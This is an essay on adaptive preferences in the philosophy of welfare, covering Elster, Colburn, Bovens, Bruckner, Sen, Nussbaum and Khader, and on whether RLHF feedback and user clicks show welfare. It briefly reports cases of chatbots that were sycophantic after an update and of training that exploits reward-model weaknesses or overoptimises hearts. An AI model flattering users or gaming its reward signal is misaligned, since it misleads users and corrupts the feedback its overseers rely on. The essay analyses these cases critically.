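# Adaptive preferences and human feedback as evidence of welfare

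## From human feedback to claims about welfare

An adaptive preference is a preference a person holds because of what she believes she can or cannot have. A common example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In the philosopher Jon Elster's strict sense of the term, the person is unaware that her preference has adjusted. Adaptive preferences are a problem for judging how well people's lives are going by whether they get what they want. People with few options may come to want little, and then get what they want and say so even though their lives are going badly.

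Developers of AI systems rely on people's wants in a similar way. They train chatbots, and the recommender systems that pick which posts or videos a person sees, on human feedback, which includes ratings, comparisons, clicks, time spent and other responses. Some developers describe a goal that goes well beyond these responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, an account of work on Meta's chatbot, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the aim as "utility, delight, and trust" for the people who use the model, though they do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction directly. Moving from such responses to a claim about someone's welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her, requires an argument for the steps in between.

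### Paid comparisons and recorded behaviour

Most of this feedback comes from users or from data workers, who are paid to label data or rate the outputs of AI systems. In a typical task, a data worker reads a request and two or more answers from a model, then marks which answer is better. In *Lecture 8* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert gives two reasons why developers ask for comparisons. People can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, and many requests, such as one for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, have no correct answer to check against. The layout of the task affects what it records. Some interfaces let the worker declare a tie, but the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models had no midpoint, so a worker who saw no difference still had to lean one way.

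Users give some feedback deliberately, such as a thumbs-up, and some as a by-product of using the product, such as whether they carry on the conversation or come back the next day. Han and colleagues built their training data from the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply, which about 0.1% of its messages receive. They labelled each reply by whether it had a heart and trained a model to predict the chance of one. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with engagement, the measured use of a product. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

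OpenAI took a similar step in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT's users to the reward signals used to train an update. It withdrew the update after ChatGPT became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI concluded that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

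### How comparisons become a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce outputs that score highly on a learned prediction of what people will prefer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls it the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a well-known early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

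1. About 40 contractors, whom the team hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained a language model to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, from best to worst. A ranking of four gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36.
3. The team fitted a reward model to these comparisons. This is a second neural network, which assigns a score to any answer, with higher scores for the answers that people preferred.
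4. The team then adjusted the language model by trial and error so that its answers scored higher, with a penalty for straying too far from the model of step 1.

The penalty is there because the score is imperfect. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without it, training can drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses without being any better. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. The comparisons can also come from other AI systems or automatic checks, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

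The usual way of getting from comparisons to scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. If 100 data workers compare A with B and 80 pick A, fitting the scores means finding the gap that makes those votes most probable. The formula returns 0.80 when the gap is the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39. If 60 out of 100 also prefer B to a third answer, C, the gap between B and C is the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. If we set C's score at zero, B scores 0.41 and A scores 1.79. The formula then predicts that A would beat C with a probability of about 0.86, although nobody has compared the two. A real reward model works on the same principle with far more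 comparisons, and because it computes the score from the text, it can score answers that no one has rated.

The votes determine only the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves every probability the same, which is why Liu and colleagues advise reading a reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it implies. The scale has no zero point above which an answer counts as good, so three dreadful answers could get the same scores as three excellent ones. The scores also don't measure strength of feeling, since 80 workers who slightly prefer A count as much as 80 who find B appalling. Engineers know this. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the reward model a proxy and warns against treating its raw score as an absolute utility. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a reward model fitted to human comparisons with this formula, puts "quality" in quotation marks.

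### Revealed preference

In economics, a revealed preference is a preference inferred from what someone chooses among the available options. Paul Samuelson introduced the approach in 1938 to study consumer demand without measuring consumers' mental states. In the simplest version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, a person counts as finding X at least as good as Y if she picks X from some set of options that also contains Y.

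People's choices do not always fit a consistent ranking. The same entry describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely takes nothing when a single apple is left in the fruit basket, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. An observer would infer from the first choice that she prefers no fruit to an apple, and from the second that she prefers an apple to no fruit, even though her taste for apples is the same in both cases.

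*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) finds the economists' assumption in both RLHF and recommender systems, whose designers often presume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding. Since people make mistakes, engineers usually allow for some noise. They assume that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is what the option is worth to the chooser and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

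The votes determine only the product of β and the difference in worth. Careful workers who see a small difference between two answers produce the same data as careless workers who see a large one. The fit is also just as good if β and the difference both change sign, which would mean that workers reliably choose the answer they like less. Nobody believes this of data workers, but as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, citing Armstrong and Mindermann, even a rule that favours simpler explanations does not exclude it. It is reasonable to believe that people mostly choose what they prefer, but that belief has to come from something other than the choices.

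### Three theories of welfare

Even if the preference is known, how it relates to welfare depends on what welfare is. Philosophers commonly sort theories of welfare into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out.

Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace, without her actually doing these things. Many people think it would be a mistake to plug in, and if they are right, something besides experience matters.

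According to the preference-satisfaction theory, welfare consists in getting what one prefers. The theory owes much of its popularity to economics, because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, while choices can be observed. The simple version has trouble with cases like that of a man raised from early childhood to be a monk, who turns down life as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either. He gets what he prefers, but he might have been better off outside the monastery. Many defenders therefore count only informed preferences, those a person would have with full relevant information and sound reasoning. These are rarely easy to identify.

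Objective-list theorists say that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a related view, on which welfare consists of material conditions such as food, shelter and healthcare. Critics find it elitist to tell people that something they neither want nor enjoy is good for them. The usual replies are that a theory can be elitist and true, and that believing something is good for people does not justify forcing it on them.

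One can also reject the preference-satisfaction theory and go on using preferences as evidence of welfare under stated conditions, which is the evidential view.

### From response to preference, and from preference to welfare

Anyone who treats a person's feedback as evidence of her welfare makes two inferences, either of which can fail without the other. The first is from her recorded response to a preference (she chose this, so she prefers it), and the second is from that preference to her welfare (she prefers this, so having it is better for her).

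Suppose a tenant rates her damp flat "good" on a form. She is under no pressure, she understands the question, and she would turn down any of the other flats she believes she could afford. We can correctly infer from her response that she prefers this flat to those. It is much less clear whether living there is good for her, since she coughs all winter and has never lived anywhere dry. A hedonist would ask how her days feel, including the coughing. On the simple preference-satisfaction theory, she is doing well as far as housing goes. A theorist who counts only informed preferences would ask what she would choose if she knew what damp does to the lungs and what a dry flat is like. If health or decent shelter belongs on the objective list, she is badly off regardless of how she rates the flat.

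Her preference may be adaptive, meaning she has stopped wanting a dry flat because she thinks she will never have one. Or she may want one as much as ever and have changed only what she means by "good", to "good, for somewhere I can afford". This is scale adaptation, and it doesn't change how she ranks flats. The form cannot show which of these has happened.

If the landlord reads the forms and the tenant fears for her lease, the weak inference is the one from feedback to preference, because "good" is poor evidence even of what she prefers. Hearts on Meta's chatbot have a milder version of this problem. Han and colleagues noticed that users often add a heart to close a conversation warmly, so a user who hearts a farewell may only be saying goodbye. When the team gave hearts the heaviest weight they tried in training, the rate of hearts rose by 28% in a live test. They also found that optimizing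 too strongly for hearts could produce replies that kept ending with "Bye! Sending Love!"

Even a sincere and well-informed preference can differ from what would best serve a person's own welfare, because people care about more than themselves. They also choose out of concern for others, a sense of justice, or commitment to a tradition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it does not seem possible to tie preference strongly to both choice and welfare. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, traces a long deadlock in welfare economics to this problem and argues that "preference" has two senses, one closely connected with choice and the other with welfare.

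### Whose welfare

A data worker usually judges outputs meant for other people, while a user's behaviour concerns the user, so the two kinds of data raise different questions.

Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and they concede that a contractor could get this wrong from the prompt alone. They also told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A worker could therefore reverse her ranking of the same two answers between these stages without any change in her own tastes. Coyne distinguishes several ways to interpret such a judgment. It may extend the designers' own views to cases they have no time to decide, it may be evidence about some fact or about what the community thinks, or it may have authority of its own if the raters are a fair sample of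 the public. The worker is not reporting on her own welfare under any of these interpretations, and what her ratings show about other people's welfare depends on how well she can judge it.

When the feedback comes from a user, the person who responds is also the person whose welfare is in question. It is still doubtful whether her clicks reflect her preferences and whether those preferences are good for her. These doubts are stronger when a company profits from the clicks. Ouyang and colleagues note that a business customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which is not necessarily what those people want.

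Developers sometimes ask data workers about their own welfare. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey by Ouyang and colleagues, 17 agreed that the pay was fair. Their answers resemble the tenant's because they concern the workers themselves and may depend on what other work the workers think they could get.

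## Elster's account of sour grapes

It is hard to judge a housing policy by whether tenants get what they want if a tenant has stopped wanting a dry flat, because the policy itself may have made the want disappear. Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, asked more generally why the satisfaction of people's wants should settle what is just, or what a society should choose, if those wants may come from a process that pre-empts the choice. A slightly different version of the essay became a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983).

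Elster's main target is utilitarianism, the view that the best policy is the one that produces the most total welfare, and especially versions that measure welfare by how far people get what they want. Since the fox thinks the grapes are sour, a utilitarian of this kind sees no loss in keeping him away from them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he was convinced he would never get them, so it would be strange to justify keeping him away by pointing out that he doesn't want any.

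Elster believes that other theories face the same difficulty if they rely on wants at any point. John Rawls's theory of justice compares people's shares of basic goods, such as income and liberties, rather than their satisfaction. But when one person has more income and another has more liberty, deciding which share is better requires someone's preferences, and those preferences may be adaptive.

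### The argument against utilitarianism

The argument runs as follows.

1. Utilitarians of this kind rank policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. They take the wants as given, except perhaps where people don't know enough about the alternatives.
2. People tend to adjust their wants to what they believe they can get.
3. Policies change what people can get, and so they also change what people want.
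4. A policy that takes away an option may therefore take away the want for it too, in which case the utilitarian's count shows no loss.

Elster raises two objections on this basis, which the philosopher Richard Holton restates in a preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*. First, if people's wants adapted without limit, they would end up satisfied whatever we did, so utilitarianism could not tell us what to do. Second, it seems wrong that satisfying an adapted want is good enough, since the fox would have been better off if someone had given him the grapes.

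In this form, the charge that utilitarianism gives no guidance rests on the extreme assumption that people adapt completely. Hardly anyone could learn to want hunger or toothache. If people adapt only in part, a utilitarian can still rank policies, though she will underrate the harm of taking away whatever people can learn to live without.

The other charge can be made with a single fox, but it relies on our intuition that he has lost something. Elster admits that the role of such intuitions in ethics is poorly understood. If they vary between cultures, it is hard to see why they should count against a theory meant to hold everywhere, and if everyone shares them, they may only reflect our biology. He uses them anyway, because he doesn't see how a theory of justice could do without them.

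*Rationality and Want-Satisfaction* (2008) defends utilitarians' starting point against Elster by arguing that it is generally good for people to get what they want. This claim is weaker than the one he attacks, since someone could accept it and still agree with him that want satisfaction should not be the only thing that counts.

### What makes a preference adaptive

Elster defines adaptive preferences by the process that produces them. A person wants something she can't have and finds the tension hard to live with. Her wants then change in a way that relieves it, without her intending or noticing the change. Elster calls this process causal, meaning that it happens "behind my back" and that a drive produces it, whereas a deliberate change starts with a decision. He likens the drive to the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding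 attitudes that clash.

The process usually lowers a person's opinion of what she can't have without changing her opinion of what she can have. It also tends to overshoot, so she ends up wanting less than she could get. Elster presents these as tendencies, and a preference can be adaptive without showing either.

The definition does not require the person to be badly off. A millionaire who fails to buy a yacht and then comes to believe he never much cared for sailing may have an adaptive preference. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that Elster's notion covers only a process, whereas Amartya Sen, Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader are concerned with people who adapt to deprivation.

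Several other processes have similar causes or similar results.

| Process | Example | How it differs from adaptive preference formation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | A farm labourer moves to the city and discovers that he likes it | Moving back would not by itself undo the change |
| Precommitment | A couple marry so that neither can leave on a whim | They limit their options because of what they want |
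| Character planning | A Stoic trains himself to want only what he can have | He changes his wants knowingly and on purpose |
| Addiction | A smoker craves cigarettes more the longer he smokes | Repeated use creates the want, and no lack of alternatives is needed |
| Rationalisation | A man who misses a promotion decides that his superiors fear his ability | He misjudges the facts and still wants the job |
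| Counteradaptive wanting | A man in Paris would rather live in London, and in London would rather live in Paris | His wants move away from what he has |
| Coercion | A robber makes a cashier hand over the money | She acts against her wants, which stay as they were |
| Manipulation | A government conditions its citizens to be content with little | Somebody else changes their wants on purpose |

Learning matters most to Elster's argument, because utilitarians can account for preferences that change through learning. Suppose that farm work pays less than factory work and that labourers stay on the land because they prefer it. Sen had suggested that their reluctance to move should carry less weight if their tastes would change once they had moved. If their tastes would change because they learned what city life is like, a utilitarian can give more weight to the preferences of people who have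 tried both city and farm life. But if labourers come to prefer wherever they live, and would soon prefer the farm again if they went back, their preferences give no reason to move them or to leave them where they are.

Elster uses reversibility to distinguish adaptive preferences from preferences changed by learning, though he does not think it settles every case, since some addictions, like learned preferences, are irreversible. He also sees a drawback in too much learning. He thinks children who spent every second year in the countryside would make a more informed choice between town and country but would have less character.

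A man who misses a promotion might respond with rationalisation, adaptation or character planning. If he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, he is rationalising. If he concludes that the top job isn't worth having, his preference has adapted. If he decides to make something of the free time that the lesser job allows, he is engaging in character planning. Holton notes that the fox himself is a slightly awkward example, because he makes a mistake about the grapes. A purer case of adaptation would be a fox who knew that the grapes were sweet and had stopped wanting them.

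Counteradaptive wants can ruin a person. Elster takes an example from the economist von Weizsäcker, retold here with a person who always wants more of whatever she has less of. She starts with half a unit of bread and one and a half units of wine. She gladly trades them for three quarters of a unit of bread and half a unit of wine, then for a quarter of bread and three quarters of wine, and then for three eighths of bread and a quarter of wine. Each trade gives her more of what she had less of, but together they reduce her holdings from two units to five eighths of a unit. Losing such wants would make her both freer and better off, so they pose less of a problem for ethics than adaptive preferences, where freedom and welfare can conflict.

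The categories can also overlap in one person's life. A couple who marry to bind themselves may later want to stay together only because leaving has become so difficult. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, discusses a soldier who asks to go to the front, perhaps hoping that combat will make him brave. He deliberately restricts his options and then relies on adaptation to change him.

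### Rulers who benefit from resignation

When people want only the little they can get, those in power benefit, which can suggest that they arranged it. The political theorist Steven Lukes described getting others to have the desires you want them to have as the supreme exercise of power. Elster thinks this confuses the claim that rulers deliberately produce contentment in their subjects with the claim that the contentment exists because it is useful to the rulers.

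He rejects both. Drawing on the historian Paul Veyne's work on authority in the ancient world, he argues that rulers can instil helpful beliefs and values by the way they behave, but only if they aren't trying to. He compares this to other states that we cannot bring about by aiming at them, as when someone orders a friend to be spontaneous. He argues that subjects become content because they themselves find constant frustration intolerable, not because their contentment is useful to rulers. They may go on to invent an ideology that justifies their oppression, but that doesn't mean they created the oppression.

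The point about explanation is sound, because a landlord may profit from a tenant's low hopes without having done anything to lower them. Elster's doubts about deliberate influence are harder to accept as a general rule. He himself treats manipulation as a real possibility and condemns it outright, and evidence about ancient rulers has little bearing on, say, AI systems that can shape their users' wants.

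### Two tests

Elster comes to his tests through a puzzle about freedom. Isaiah Berlin observed that if being free meant being able to do whatever one wants, a ruler could make people freer by conditioning them to want less. Elster answers that a free person can do what she autonomously wants to do. He admits that he cannot define an autonomous want, but he thinks he can rule out adaptive ones. If a person wants to do something and knows that she is free both to do it and not to do it, her want does not come from a lack of alternatives, though it may have some other disreputable origin.

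The test's result depends on how we describe what the tenant wants. She is free to turn down her flat for another damp one, so her wish to rent this particular flat passes. But she is not free to live somewhere dry, so the test cannot rule out that she accepts damp because she has no alternative.

Unmet wants are also indirect evidence against adaptation, since someone who wants many things she cannot have evidently does not habitually limit her wants to her options. For welfare, as opposed to freedom, Elster claims only that adaptation is less likely the more options people have and the further their wants go beyond them. He is suspicious when the best thing a person can get is also the best thing she can think of.

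Yet a successful Stoic would arouse the same suspicion, so Elster tentatively adds another condition. If a person strictly prefers x to y when she has one set of options, she should not strictly prefer y to x when she has another. She may become indifferent between things she used to rank, or start to rank things she used to see as equal, but a complete reversal goes beyond sensible adjustment. For example, a fox who gives up on grapes has no reason to switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries.

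Elster's grimmer example concerns a concentration camp. A free man prefers being free to being a prisoner, and being a prisoner to being a guard. Once he is in the camp and cannot be free, he might come to rank being a guard first, freedom second and being a prisoner last. This reverses part of his earlier ranking and so fails the condition. If he had instead become indifferent between being free and being a prisoner, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would credit him with truly Stoic self-mastery.

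### Wants before and after industrialisation

To show what is at stake for utilitarians, Elster asks whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing. He compares pre-industrial society (x), industrial society as it actually developed (y) and an industrial society that spreads the benefits more widely (z). He assumes that industrialisation changes what people want. The following numbers, which are made up but fit his assumptions, give the total satisfaction each society would provide.

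| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pre-industrial wants | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| With industrial wants | 3 | 7 | 12 |

Before industrialisation, people live in x, which they consider the best of the three societies, and their total utility is 10. Afterwards they live in y and have new wants, and the total is 7. They would hate to go back, since x would now give them only 3, but they are frustrated because they can imagine the third society, z, and don't have it. They now prefer y to x, even though they were happier in x.

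The conclusion a utilitarian should draw depends on what she thinks we can measure. An ordinal utilitarian uses only people's rankings. She can't recommend either option, because x is better than y by the old rankings and worse by the new ones. A cardinal utilitarian believes we can add up amounts of satisfaction, so she must favour x, because 10 is more than 7.

Elster finds this unacceptable. People in y have been released from adaptive preferences, and he does not believe that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. If it did, we could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers. He agrees with Friedrich Engels that the old life, however cosy, was unworthy of human beings. He doesn't claim that pursuing ever more goods is the best life, and he thinks it turns into a kind of addiction at some point, though not in the early stages of industrialisation.

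Elster admits that the argument has a gap, because people may have been frustrated by expecting too much rather than by wanting more. *The American Soldier*, a study of the US armed forces, found more frustration about promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were better. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive hopes raised by frequent promotions. Elster suggests that soldiers may instead have stopped suppressing their wish for promotion once they had a realistic chance of it.

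If Merton's explanation also holds for industrialisation, a utilitarian can dismiss the frustration as the product of irrational beliefs, and the case for x may disappear. Elster replies that even a modest, realistic chance of getting ahead can make people acutely dissatisfied, and that whether to accept utilitarianism should hardly depend on such facts. He says he is not fully confident in either reply.

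Mongin also objects that the example requires people before industrialisation to rank societies they could hardly have imagined, and that it breaks Elster's own rule against reversals, since people strictly prefer x to y before the change and y to x after it. Elster nonetheless counts the change as a release from adaptation, because people now want something beyond what they have. He expects the rule to have few applications, since conscious character planning is rare. But his two signs of autonomy still give conflicting results for his central example, and he has no way to decide between them.

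The example also doesn't show that adaptive preferences detract from welfare, though Elster says in a footnote that they do. He favours y on grounds of autonomy, and assumes for the sake of argument that people have less welfare in y than they had in x. To conclude that a contented tenant is badly off because her contentment is adaptive, we need a theory of welfare on which the origin of a preference matters, or something other than preferences matters.

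### Looking into the history of wants

Elster concludes that "ethics needs history" because we can't know how much weight a want deserves without finding out how it came about. He considers alternatives, such as looking at what people want to want, as Sen had proposed, or letting them revise their wants in public discussion, as Jürgen Habermas recommends. Elster thinks discussion can help, but he worries that a minority may conform merely to escape the discomfort of disagreeing, so we would still have to ask how an agreement came about.

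If someone's preferences shift whenever her options do, a record of her past choices could reveal a tendency to adapt. Elster expects this to be a crude guide, because people may adapt in some situations and not in others. Developers with years of a user's clicks have such a record, but they would also need to know which options she thought she had at each point, which clicks alone don't show.

### Colburn's repair

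Elster objects to adaptive preferences because they are not autonomous, so his objection depends on what he means by autonomy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds no satisfactory definition. In his 1983 book, Elster settles for treating autonomy as a "mere residual", whatever is left after we set aside the wants produced by a list of suspect processes. Colburn objects that this is circular, because Elster uses the list to define autonomy, but we need to know what autonomy is to explain why adaptation belongs on the list.

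The circularity makes it hard to explain why character planning is acceptable but adaptation is not, since both fit a person's wants to her options. Colburn finds three attempted explanations in Elster's work and rejects each.

- Elster calls adaptation purely causal and character planning a conscious strategy. But planning has causes too, unless it somehow escapes the laws of physics.
- He says that adaptation is unconscious. But so are the processes that make us want food or sleep, and those wants are no threat to autonomy.
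- He says that drives shape adaptive preferences, while planners act on preferences about their own preferences. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, about a wife who wants to have only obedient desires and so unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. Her desire to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a society with few openings for independent women.

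Colburn proposes that an autonomous person decides for herself what is valuable and lives accordingly. She need not have thought about her values explicitly, as long as she would endorse them if she did. Her judgement must also be independent, so it can't result from covert influence. An influence is covert if it can only explain what she wants while it stays hidden.

He illustrates this with a case from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. The audience comes out wanting ice cream and thinking that they want it for its taste. Similarly, the fox cannot believe that the grapes are sour while knowing that his only reason for thinking so is that they are out of reach. By contrast, someone who learns why she gets hungry can go on being hungry for that reason. Character planning passes the test because a Stoic knows what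 he is doing from the start.

This distinction is clearer than any of Elster's own. If adaptation has to stay hidden from the person, asking her why she prefers something will not uncover it. Some cases are harder to classify. Colburn mentions someone who fails to change his own wants and hires an expert to change them by covert methods. Colburn counts this as character planning because the person made the crucial decision knowingly, even though the method is hidden from him.

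Deliberately changing one's own desires can also be troubling. In *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003), David Zimmerman worries about people with drastically limited options who deliberately get rid of the desires that make them unhappy. They don't deceive themselves or anyone else, but it is hard to treat the desires they end up with as evidence that they are doing well.

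### Bovens on coherence

In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) offers another way to distinguish the two, based on the preferences a person ends up with. He argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and that sour grapes does not. As Colburn explains the difference, someone with sour grapes changes his ranking of a particular option without rethinking what makes options of that kind desirable, while a character planner also changes his reasons for the ranking.

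The man who missed his promotion has inconsistent preferences if he still values responsibility and good pay in any other job but no longer sees any attraction in the one he failed to get. A planner, by contrast, might come to care more about leisure, which would give him a reason to prefer the lesser job and others like it. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* develops the related idea that some people with adaptive preferences go wrong by changing the meaning of the reasons behind those preferences.

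Zimmerman gives the best answer to Bovens, objecting that looking only at the content of preferences misses important kinds of adaptation. The man might stop caring about responsibility and pay altogether without noticing. His preferences would then be coherent, but even more adaptive than before. So a coherent ranking does not rule out adaptation, even though an incoherent one can be a sign of it.

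### Bruckner's defence

Donald Bruckner questions whether there is anything wrong with most adaptive preferences. His reply to Colburn, *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), distinguishes the cause of a preference from the reasons that justify it. A woman who learns that the cinema made her want ice cream may decide to have some anyway, because she likes it. The hidden cause gives her no reason to think that ice cream is bad. Colburn allows that she may find reasons of her own, in which case the cinema's trick no longer fully explains what she wants. But in allowing this, he seems to concede that a preference can have a bad origin and still be for something worth having.

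In his earlier paper, *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), Bruckner argues that many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. This is plausible in everyday cases. For example, a pianist who fails to make a career on stage may come to love teaching, and we need not assume that she would still rather perform. Bruckner's test is whether a person would endorse her preference on reflection. He later made explicit that she must reflect on both what she prefers and how she came to prefer it.

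The strongest case against him is Friedman's example of an obedient wife, who would endorse her obedient desires because she has learned to value obedience. Asking her to reflect on her upbringing helps somewhat, since she might be shocked to learn how few choices it left her. But she would judge her upbringing by standards she acquired from it, and the more completely she had adapted, the more likely she would be to approve.

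## Adaptation to deprivation and what is wrong with it

Criticising the obedient wife's desires requires a standard that does not come from her upbringing. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader look for one in how people live, such as whether they have enough to eat or can leave a violent home.

Their work changed the meaning of "adaptive preference" from a preference formed in a faulty way to the preference of someone who has got used to having too little. The term no longer covers the millionaire who stops caring about yachts, but it may now cover a woman who knows exactly why she has settled for too little food, whom Elster would exclude.

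### Satisfied and deprived

Sen objects to measuring how well people live by how happy or satisfied they are. In a passage that LibreTexts quotes, he writes that what seems feasible affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". A person who is hungry, homeless and ill can therefore score high on a happiness scale if she has learned to expect little and to enjoy small mercies.

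*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) retells one of his examples, from India in 1944, just after the Great Bengal Famine. When asked about their health, 48.5% of widowers described it as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did, although more of the widows were malnourished. A government that allocated healthcare by these answers would have put the men first.

The figures show that people's own reports can be a very poor measure of their health, but not why. The widows may have stopped wanting better health, or they may have wanted it and seen no point in complaining. They may also have meant something worse by "ill" than the men did, which would be scale adaptation. Sen doesn't have to choose between these explanations, since the answers mislead in every case. His argument therefore counts against satisfaction as a measure of welfare, but it doesn't establish that people's preferences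 have changed, since a widow who calls her health good may still prefer being well fed to being hungry.

Sen proposes looking instead at people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do and be things they have reason to value, such as being well nourished. On this approach, the widows have a claim to healthcare whether or not they feel the lack of it.

### Nussbaum's list

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes several women in India. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her, and seems to have thought of the beatings as painful but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma worked without protest at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them. Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in a desert village in Andhra Pradesh that had no reliable clean water. They had apparently not thought of themselves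 as malnourished until a government programme encouraged them to look at their situation differently. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

Nussbaum wants to avoid two extremes. "Subjective welfarists" treat all existing preferences as equal for political purposes and add them up, so they would have to say that the village didn't need clean water as long as nobody asked for it. "Platonists" think that what people want has no bearing on what is good for them, so they would ignore that the women are pleased with the changes and would not go back.

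Her own answer is a list of central capabilities that every government should guarantee, including a life of normal length, bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason and play. People don't have to use these capabilities, so a person with plenty of food may fast, for example. If people are in the habit of not wanting an item on the list, their preference carries no weight when a society settles its basic principles, but an equally unreflective habit of wanting the item does carry weight.

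Nussbaum therefore judges a preference by whether the thing wanted is good, and she thinks Elster needed a theory of what is good. People often give up childhood dreams, such as becoming a great opera singer, without noticing and are no worse off. She also discusses videos that SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, uses to show poor women what others like them have achieved. We regard the resulting change in their wants as progress, but we would not if the videos taught women to hide at home and put up with beatings. Nussbaum concludes that we already rely on a view of what is worth wanting. A defender of informed preferences could reply that videos of the second kind would mislead women about their options, so the example doesn't prove that we need a list of things worth wanting.

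*What are Adaptive Preferences?* points out that the list is also circular. Nussbaum hopes that people from different cultures will come to agree on it, but she discounts the views of those who reject an item. The paper proposes discounting someone's rejection of a capability only if she has never had it. A person who enters a religious order after a comfortable life can then count as evidence that comfort is dispensable, but a woman who has never known comfort cannot. This removes the circularity, but it means that the people who have the least get no say in whether the things they lack are essential.

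### Khader's definition and procedure

Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, argued that accounts based on a lack of autonomy pick out the wrong preferences and give public institutions little practical help. She concluded that we cannot identify adaptive preferences without a theory of the good. In a book published in 2011 she offered a definition, which LibreTexts quotes. A preference is adaptive if

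1. it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing,
2. she formed it under conditions that do not favour basic flourishing, and
3. we do not think she would have formed it under conditions that do.

In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Ann Cudd quotes another passage of the book that words the third condition differently. In that passage, we must believe that people might be persuaded to change the preference if they examined it and experienced better conditions. The two wordings can give different results. For example, a hostage who grows attached to her kidnapper would never have done so in freedom, but she may remain attached long after her release.

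Khader keeps the idea of flourishing vague and minimal, because cultures agree more about the basics of a good life than about the rest. For her, a preference can count as adaptive even if the person is rational, knows what has happened, and hasn't lowered her opinion of what she can't have. Khader also avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference, because she doesn't want to portray poor women as mere products of their circumstances.

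Khader's procedure is meant for aid workers and public institutions. An aid worker who suspects that a group has adaptive preferences starts by talking with its members to find out how those preferences affect their basic flourishing. If she still suspects this afterward, she and the group work out together what to change and how. Khader warns of three mistakes that can be made in this process.

- The aid worker may take a lack of options for a preference, when people are only making the best of a bad situation.
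- She may overlook a trade-off. A woman who risks HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband may be protecting her income and her physical safety, and may care about her health as much as anyone.
- She may take an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

Where a choice is reasonable in the circumstances, Khader recommends changing the circumstances and leaving the preference alone.

The procedure works best when people want to flourish and disagree with the aid worker only about how. Khader admits that some people don't want to flourish, and that these are the difficult cases for her. Elster's worry that people conform in public discussion also applies here. Villagers may agree with an aid worker because she controls the budget.

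Cudd objects to Khader's reasons for abandoning autonomy. Khader argues that treating these women as lacking autonomy would be disrespectful or ineffective. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that they have autonomy.

### Three hard cases

Which of the following three people have adaptive preferences depends on the definition. A woman in a poor household serves her husband and children first, eats what is left, and says she has enough. Another woman, deaf from birth, is happy with her life and has no wish to hear. A man takes a job in a quarry with no protection from the dust, because every other job he can get pays too little to feed his family.

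| | Eats last | Deaf and content | Dangerous job |
|---|---|---|---|
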